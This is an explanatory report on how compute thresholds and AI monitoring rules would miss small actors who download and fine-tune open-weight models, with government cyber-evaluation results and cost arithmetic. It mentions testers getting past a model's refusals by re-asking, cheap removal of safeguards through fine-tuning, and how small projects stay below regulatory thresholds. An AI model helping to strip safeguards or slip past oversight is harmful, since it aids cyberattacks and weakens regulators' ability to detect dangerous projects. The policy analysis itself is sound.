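# Small actors, open-weight models and the detection of dangerous AI projects

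## Why do efforts to spot dangerous AI projects watch the largest ones?

Monitoring AI development means finding out who is building powerful AI systems, where, and with what precautions. Governments want to know because a sufficiently capable system could help its users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could act against its developers' wishes. Most monitoring schemes, in force or proposed, concentrate on the developers that train the largest models. Training these models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, so the developers are few and fairly easy to find. However, some developers publish their trained models for anyone to download, which allows a startup, a criminal group or one person with rented chips to run or alter a model they could never have afforded to train.

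### How developers train and release a model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights or parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. To train a model, the developer feeds it examples, mostly text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model predicts badly. The first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a comparatively small set of examples to give it new skills or to make it refuse harmful requests. Running the finished model is called inference.

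Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, training the 70-billion-parameter model on one chip would take more than 4,000 weeks, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about half a million weeks.

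Who can use a model, and how, depends on whether its developer releases the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, so it can filter inputs and outputs and shut down suspicious accounts. If the developer instead posts the weights online, making the model open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, run and fine-tune them without the developer seeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that open weights help researchers and firms with little money, but also that nobody can recall the weights after release, users can remove the safeguards more easily, and misuse is harder to prevent or trace.

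### The case for scale as a signal

Compute is convenient to watch because it is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that advanced training needs large data centres and a lot of power, which outsiders can detect. Chips are also easy to count, and much easier to withhold from a buyer than data or algorithms. Very few companies make chips or the machines that produce them.

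Heim and Koessler turned this into an argument about regulation. Their main claim is that training compute correlates with risk. They reason that more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, along regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater ability. Greater ability increases the risk because people can misuse the model for worse things and because more people rely on it.

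There are also practical reasons to use compute. A developer can estimate it from the design and the data before training begins, so a regulator can attach conditions to the training itself. A cloud company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing any code. Evading a compute threshold is difficult because, with the same methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, assuming optimistic rental prices. A threshold in that range does not affect startups and university groups.

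Heim and Koessler count this last property as a merit, and it is one for regulating companies. But a filter designed to spare small actors also provides no information about them, which is a problem for anyone worried about them. The advice to count only pre-training compute has the same drawback. It is based on the fact that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, and that people fine-tune too many versions to re-measure each one. Yet Heim and Koessler accept that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They want evaluators to fine-tune a model when testing what it can do. This is sensible for a model a regulator already knows about, but it does not reveal who fine-tunes the model later.

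Because none of the three correlations is perfect, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and recommend it only as an "initial filter" that selects models for closer testing. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes a field split between those who, like the researcher Sara Hooker, would avoid compute thresholds because they consider them poor proxies, and those who would keep the thresholds but combine them with closer measures of risk.

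Better data on the link between compute and ability have since come from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times more compute was associated with a rise in score from, for example, 30% to about 49%. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Across all 809, it explained only 32% of the differences, and developers' methods and the peculiarities of individual models explained most of the rest. Over the period, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

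The study relies on outside estimates for many closed models and leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since become standard. Still, it is fairly clear that compute is a good guide to which model is the most capable in the world, but a poor guide to the abilities of the many models below it, which are the ones within a small actor's reach.

Reasoning models raise a further difficulty, because extra computing at the time of use can partly replace training. In an illustrative example from *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts. The paper concludes that training thresholds are necessary but not sufficient.

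### What preemption needs from detection

Preemption is action to stop a project before it causes harm, by legal, technical or physical means. It requires earlier detection than ordinary regulation, which can impose a fine after the event. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the nuclear arms control notion of breakout time, which is the time an actor would need to carry out a given prohibited activity. Anyone who wants to intervene has to discover the project, confirm what it is, and act within that time.

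*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, preferably through cyberattacks. This only works if a state can tell such projects from acceptable uses of AI, and the paper suggests using inspections and espionage to do so. Its remark that a software flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies assumes that the spies already know which companies to target.

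A large training run suits these demands well. It lasts for months in a building that is hard to hide, and the system does not exist until the run is well advanced. Timing matters because a finished model is easy to run and copy. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many machines. Nobody has a method for proving that every copy is gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments need to know about dangerous systems before they exist, and that there will be no clear sign when it is too late.

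### Which systems count as dangerous

Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four criteria:

- it can directly cause catastrophic harm;
- it can give substantial help in developing systems that cause such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop systems that do.

The first two criteria describe what a system can do today, which a developer can test before release. The two about modification matter more for small actors. A model that refuses every harmful request and shows no dangerous skill in any test may still meet these criteria if a modest amount of further training would change the result. The decisive event is then the release of the weights, which happens in public, months or years before any small project starts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*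 (2026) likewise advises that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Barnett and Scher conclude that if fine-tuning can make a model dangerous, authorities monitoring compute need to worry about even small amounts of it.

However, the definition sets no limit on the effort that goes into modifying a model, and with enough further training an engineer could turn almost any model into almost any other. Taken literally, the criteria might cover every model. They become usable once they include a limit. For small actors, a reasonable limit is a few hundred chips, owned or rented, plus whatever data and skill such a group can find.

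### Three routes for a small actor

A small actor can use a released model as it is, modify one, or train a new one. These routes leave very different traces.

Using a released model requires no training. The actor needs a few chips and a downloaded copy of the model. The danger depends on what the model can already do and whether its safeguards hold. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

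Modifying a model usually means fine-tuning it, either to remove its refusals or to add knowledge and skills. Removing refusals takes little data, but adding new skills may require examples that are hard to obtain.

Training a new model is the only route that compute monitoring could reveal, and it is the most expensive. Three hundred A100 chips running continuously for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the 10²⁵ at which European rules presume systemic risk. Newer chips are several times faster, so the same number of them would come closer to that threshold. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the routes harder to separate, because a newcomer's model can gain some of the capabilities that came from someone else's large training run.

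### Where the worry comes from

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of the modification route in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They observed that fine-tuning takes orders of magnitude less compute, data and expertise than pre-training, and that research was reducing these requirements further. One technique, low-rank adaptation, cut the number of parameters to be trained in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of about 10,000 with no apparent loss of quality. Other research let strangers share the work by training a model together over slow internet connections, or by merging models they had tuned separately.

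Chan and colleagues expected cheaper fine-tuning to help malicious users. They also expected shared training to increase the number of models that should be tested, including some from anonymous developers whom no regulator could make pay for the tests. Cheaper fine-tuning would not change the motive of a small group that wants to carry out a chemical attack, but a model that coaches the group through the work would make the attack easier. States can fine-tune models too, but Chan and colleagues thought this would help them less, because investigators tracing an attack mostly lack sensors in the right places, which a better model does not supply.

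They presented this as a forecast, and the models of 2023 did not seem useful for such an attack. They were confident that users could strip safeguards cheaply, but much less sure that a small group could find the data to add a dangerous skill or manage without unwritten practical knowledge.

They also addressed the objection that if training keeps getting cheaper, small groups will soon train their own models and fine-tuning will hardly matter. If GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would still take about 12 years to reach $1,000. That halving time came from research on image recognition. Barnett cites estimates for AI in general, under which the compute needed for a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates the same drop would take between just under three years and about ten, so the answer is weaker than it looked in 2023.

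A year later, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, extended the worry from fine-tuning to the whole practice of governing AI through scale. Kembery called this practice the "Big Compute" paradigm and acknowledged its advantages: few developers to watch, advance notice of what a model will be able to do, and hardware that inspectors can find and count. He contrasted it with a "Proliferation" paradigm, in which models are small, hidden, augmented after training, trained on scattered hardware, or open-weight. Each of these traits weakens the link between danger and large data centres, and they reinforce one another.

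The evidence for the five was uneven. Open-weight models were already competing with closed ones in 2024, but the decentralised computing network that Kembery examined most closely offered 85 A100 chips, compared with about 5,400 at a middling AI company. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that distillation and distributed training had made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities. This supports the direction of his argument but doesn't settle how far the change will go.

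Kembery also proposed that authorities think of a "high water mark" rather than a "frontier", a word that directs attention to the newest and largest models. He reasoned that every model released below that mark remains available, and that a later technique may make an old one dangerous.

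## How capable are the models that anyone can download?

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model outscored recent models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta, as well as OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

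Most independent testers still put open-weight models some months behind closed ones, although a result like that can suggest they have caught up. Testers usually measure the gap as a capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. Most of their estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months.

### Estimates of the general lag

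The research group Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

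The result depends on what "significantly" means. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a lenient test. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The average gap was 8 points, about the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months. Four months is therefore probably an underestimate.

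The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. CAISI used a method from the scoring of school exams, which gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On the resulting ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher. DeepSeek's model was closest in ability to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

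CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same method and found a shorter lag of six months. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

### British tests of hacking ability

An average over many subjects can hide differences in the skills that matter most for safety. The most detailed comparison of hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

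AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which puts it four months behind them. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

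The other part of the study, called "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

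AISI concluded from both parts that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there would not necessarily succeed against a well-run company.

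The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. At the developers' list prices, a full-length run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Running the weights on rented chips might cost more or less, but at similar prices a small group could afford to repeat a failed attack many times. Refusals would not have stopped the group either, since AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

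### Stronger models since July

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* shows that it is far behind the top US models at writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to attack. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none.

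On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 came closer to the leading US models. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but had no verified success on a harder set of problems.

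Open-weight models soon got better at writing exploits, which had been a weak point. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, and in the company's own tests it trailed only two closed models on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that it could build complete exploits without human help, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic had introduced the first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, five months earlier. The company sells closed models and has an interest in stressing the danger of open ones, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out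 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes some time before users receive them. GLM-5.3 used that code to identify the flaws and write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer.

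Even so, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

AISI's most recent result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. It was the first open-weight model to reach this level, although neither model completed AISI's hardest network. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). The model reached this level even though Moonshot had said that it reduced the model's hacking ability before release, according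 to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI considers that the lag has "broadly held" since July while the abilities available to everyone have risen.

### Why the estimates differ

Different testers can reach quite different figures for the same model. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* notes that DeepSeek's own paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and its successor.

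| Model | Tester | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Its own selection | 3–6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Its own selection | 2 months or less |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several subjects | About 6 months |
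| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%, so these tests are too easy to show a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period.

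Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open-weight models plausibly do this more, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests may overstate it, because testers often run the models through outside hosting services that can degrade them. CAISI avoided that problem with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores. Its longer estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is therefore hard to dismiss as a technical error.

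Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best performance out of a model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special elicitation effort in its July study and says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. CAISI and AISI also tested closed models with some safeguards switched off. This is the right way to compare ability, but a criminal using the public version of a closed model would get less help than those scores suggest.

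Testers also count time differently. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag on the day an open-weight model appears, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI's general figure averages the lag over every day, including the weeks between releases. The choice of release date matters too. In October Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed model from June, but nobody outside the company could download the weights until November. The lag was four months if measured to the presentation and five if measured to the release of the weights. Progress is also uneven, and in July AISI cautioned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict when open-weight models would match the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

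Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones leave out closed models that developers have not released. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and may never offer its strongest one to the public. Epoch AI can only rate models with enough public test results, and says its estimate may understate the true gap for this reason. Small actors are therefore probably further behind the best existing systems than the published figures imply, though this doesn't change what the models they can download are able to do.

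### Distillation as a possible cause

The lag is short considering how much less computing power the developers of open-weight models appear to use. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its estimate for GPT-5, which is more speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eleven times as much.

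One suggested explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This is much cheaper than learning to produce such answers from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell competing models, have accused Chinese developers of doing this. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026.

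The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. This is plausible, because a model trained on a closed model's answers sees no exploits if the closed model refuses to write them. But this is an inference from test scores, and the joint British and American assessment offers no explanation. GLM-5.3 also reached a high level in exploit writing only weeks later. Axios reports that Chinese developers fine-tune their models specifically for security work, which would produce such skills without distillation.

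Better methods could also explain part of the difference in compute between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5. At the yearly savings of 3-fold to 60-fold that Barnett cites, they would account for a factor of about 2 to 7. Distillation might account for some of the rest, and so might errors in the compute estimates. The future of the lag depends partly on how much distillation contributes. A developer that relies on it has to wait for access to a stronger model, and closed developers could lengthen the wait by blocking suspicious accounts or holding models back. They can't delay a competitor this way if it makes progress through its own research.

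### Large companies set the starting point

None of the leading open-weight models comes from a small actor. Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, and by July investors valued it at about $65 billion, according to CAISI. DeepSeek and Moonshot are prominent companies whose releases make the news, and Xiaomi and Meta are far larger.

These companies usually publicise a model before anyone can download it. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would release the weights by the 27th. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on the 23rd. Moonshot also gave about a week and a half's notice of 4 November as the release date for Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. A government that follows these announcements can know fairly well which model will be a small actor's best starting point, and roughly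 when it will become available.

Tracking how a model is used is much harder once anyone can download its weights. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers without using Z.ai's service. A criminal group could do the same. An individual without rented chips has to use smaller models, but in a 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

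## Would present or proposed rules notice a small project?

Most AI rules that depend on size apply only above a certain amount of training compute, so whether they would cover a small project depends partly on how much compute it uses. Suppose a group downloads Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that nearly matched GPT-5 in January 2026, and fine-tunes it on 300 million tokens of text, about 2,500 books' worth.

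### The compute needed to fine-tune a released model

Training compute is about 6 × N × T operations for a model with N parameters trained on T tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the algorithm works out how to adjust the weights. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same formula to fine-tuning, and counts the tokens again each time the training passes over them.

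Kimi K2.5 needs less compute than its size suggests because it is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many parts for each token. According to NVIDIA, it has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens takes about 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸), or 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, would finish in 40 hours. At the rental prices behind Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, this would cost about $40.

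A real project would take more chip time, because many training runs fall well short of 40% efficiency. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% for pre-training in steady operation, and 18% when slow restarts are included. At 18%, the example would take about 90 hours on one chip.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The chips have to hold all 1 trillion of Kimi K2.5's parameters, including those that are idle for a given token. Ordinary fine-tuning also stores several more numbers for each parameter, such as its latest correction and a running average of earlier ones. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 TB in total, which would fill 200 chips with 80 GB each. A small actor could rent 200 chips for a day, but most would not need to, because low-rank adaptation leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. At 4 bits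 each, the original weights need about 0.5 TB and fit on a single server with eight H200 chips, which have 141 GB each. Software for this is easy to find. For example, NVIDIA offers a fine-tuning library that works with Alibaba's Qwen3.8, an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

Reinforcement learning takes more compute. The model attempts tasks, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well. The model has to write its own training text, and in the method that *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* describes, a reference model also processes that text. These two steps raise the total from about 6 × N × T to 10 × N × T. With 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 5,000 tokens per attempt, training Kimi K2.5 would take 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, four to five times as much as in the fine-tuning example.

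### The hardware needed to run one

A small actor who only wants to run a released model is limited mainly by memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 TB. Holding them would take 18 chips with 80 GB of memory each, 10 H200s, or 5 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

The real requirement is somewhat higher. A forum post, *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, puts the released files at about 1.56 TB, because Moonshot stored some of the weights at 16 bits. The chips also need memory for the text the model is working on, and they usually come in servers of eight. In *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user describes running the model on two such servers. Another user argues in *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* that an older server with plenty of ordinary memory would be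 enough, which would be much cheaper but slower.

Inference also takes little compute. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, would need roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a third of the compute in the fine-tuning example. *Beyond Training* compares the threshold rules of the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none imposes any duty on inference.

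### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

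Three hundred chips at the speed assumed above would pass 10²³ FLOP in about ten days, so the lower threshold can apply to a startup that trains a model from scratch. But the duties mainly concern transparency and copyright, and an open-source release removes some of them.

The Act is much more lenient toward people who modify existing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so its limit is about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 34,000 times the compute in the example. The group would have to train the model on 10 trillion tokens instead of 300 million to reach it. If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the European Commission (2025) sets the limit at a third of the legal threshold instead.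 For an ordinary general-purpose model, this is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still nearly 600 times the compute in the example. Even a modifier who exceeds the limit only has to document the changes and the new training data.

The Commission set the limit high so that companies can adapt models without extra paperwork. But the limit is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, so someone who starts from a larger and probably more capable model can use more compute to modify it before becoming a provider.

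This would matter less if the authorities had examined every capable model before its release, but several leading open-weight models were below the threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were each trained with between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the 10²⁵ that triggers the presumption of that risk. Kimi K2.5 used only slightly more than these models.

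The newest models have probably passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Moonshot has not said how much text it used to train Kimi K3, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 notes in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. With 104 billion active parameters, about 16 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold, and Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 implies about 30 trillion. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power is useful against small actors because the Commission could use it on a released model that is cheap to make dangerous.

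All of these duties fall on those who place a model on the market. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. But the Act depends on providers coming forward. A criminal group that fine-tunes a model to attack companies is unlikely to check whether it has become a provider, and fine-tuning with 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would not make it one.

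Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has applied since late July, according to *EU AI Act News* (Mayer Brown, 2026), but in September *Beyond Training* still listed the 10²⁵ threshold as in force.

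Those 36 people will probably have more large models to deal with each year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Some experts recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would make the workload manageable but would also exempt more of the models that small actors can download.

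### State and federal rules in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, but the developer must itself have used or planned to use that much compute, so downloading a large model and modifying it slightly is not enough. The main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Three hundred chips would need about 26 years to perform that many operations.

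Lawmakers in California and New York have also tried to cover models made by modifying or distilling an existing one. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that under SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have counted as a new model, and one fine-tuned with less as a derivative of the old one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Both provisions were aimed at well-funded companies. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold is about 500,000 times the compute in the example.

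President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size would contain tens of thousands of H100s. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025.

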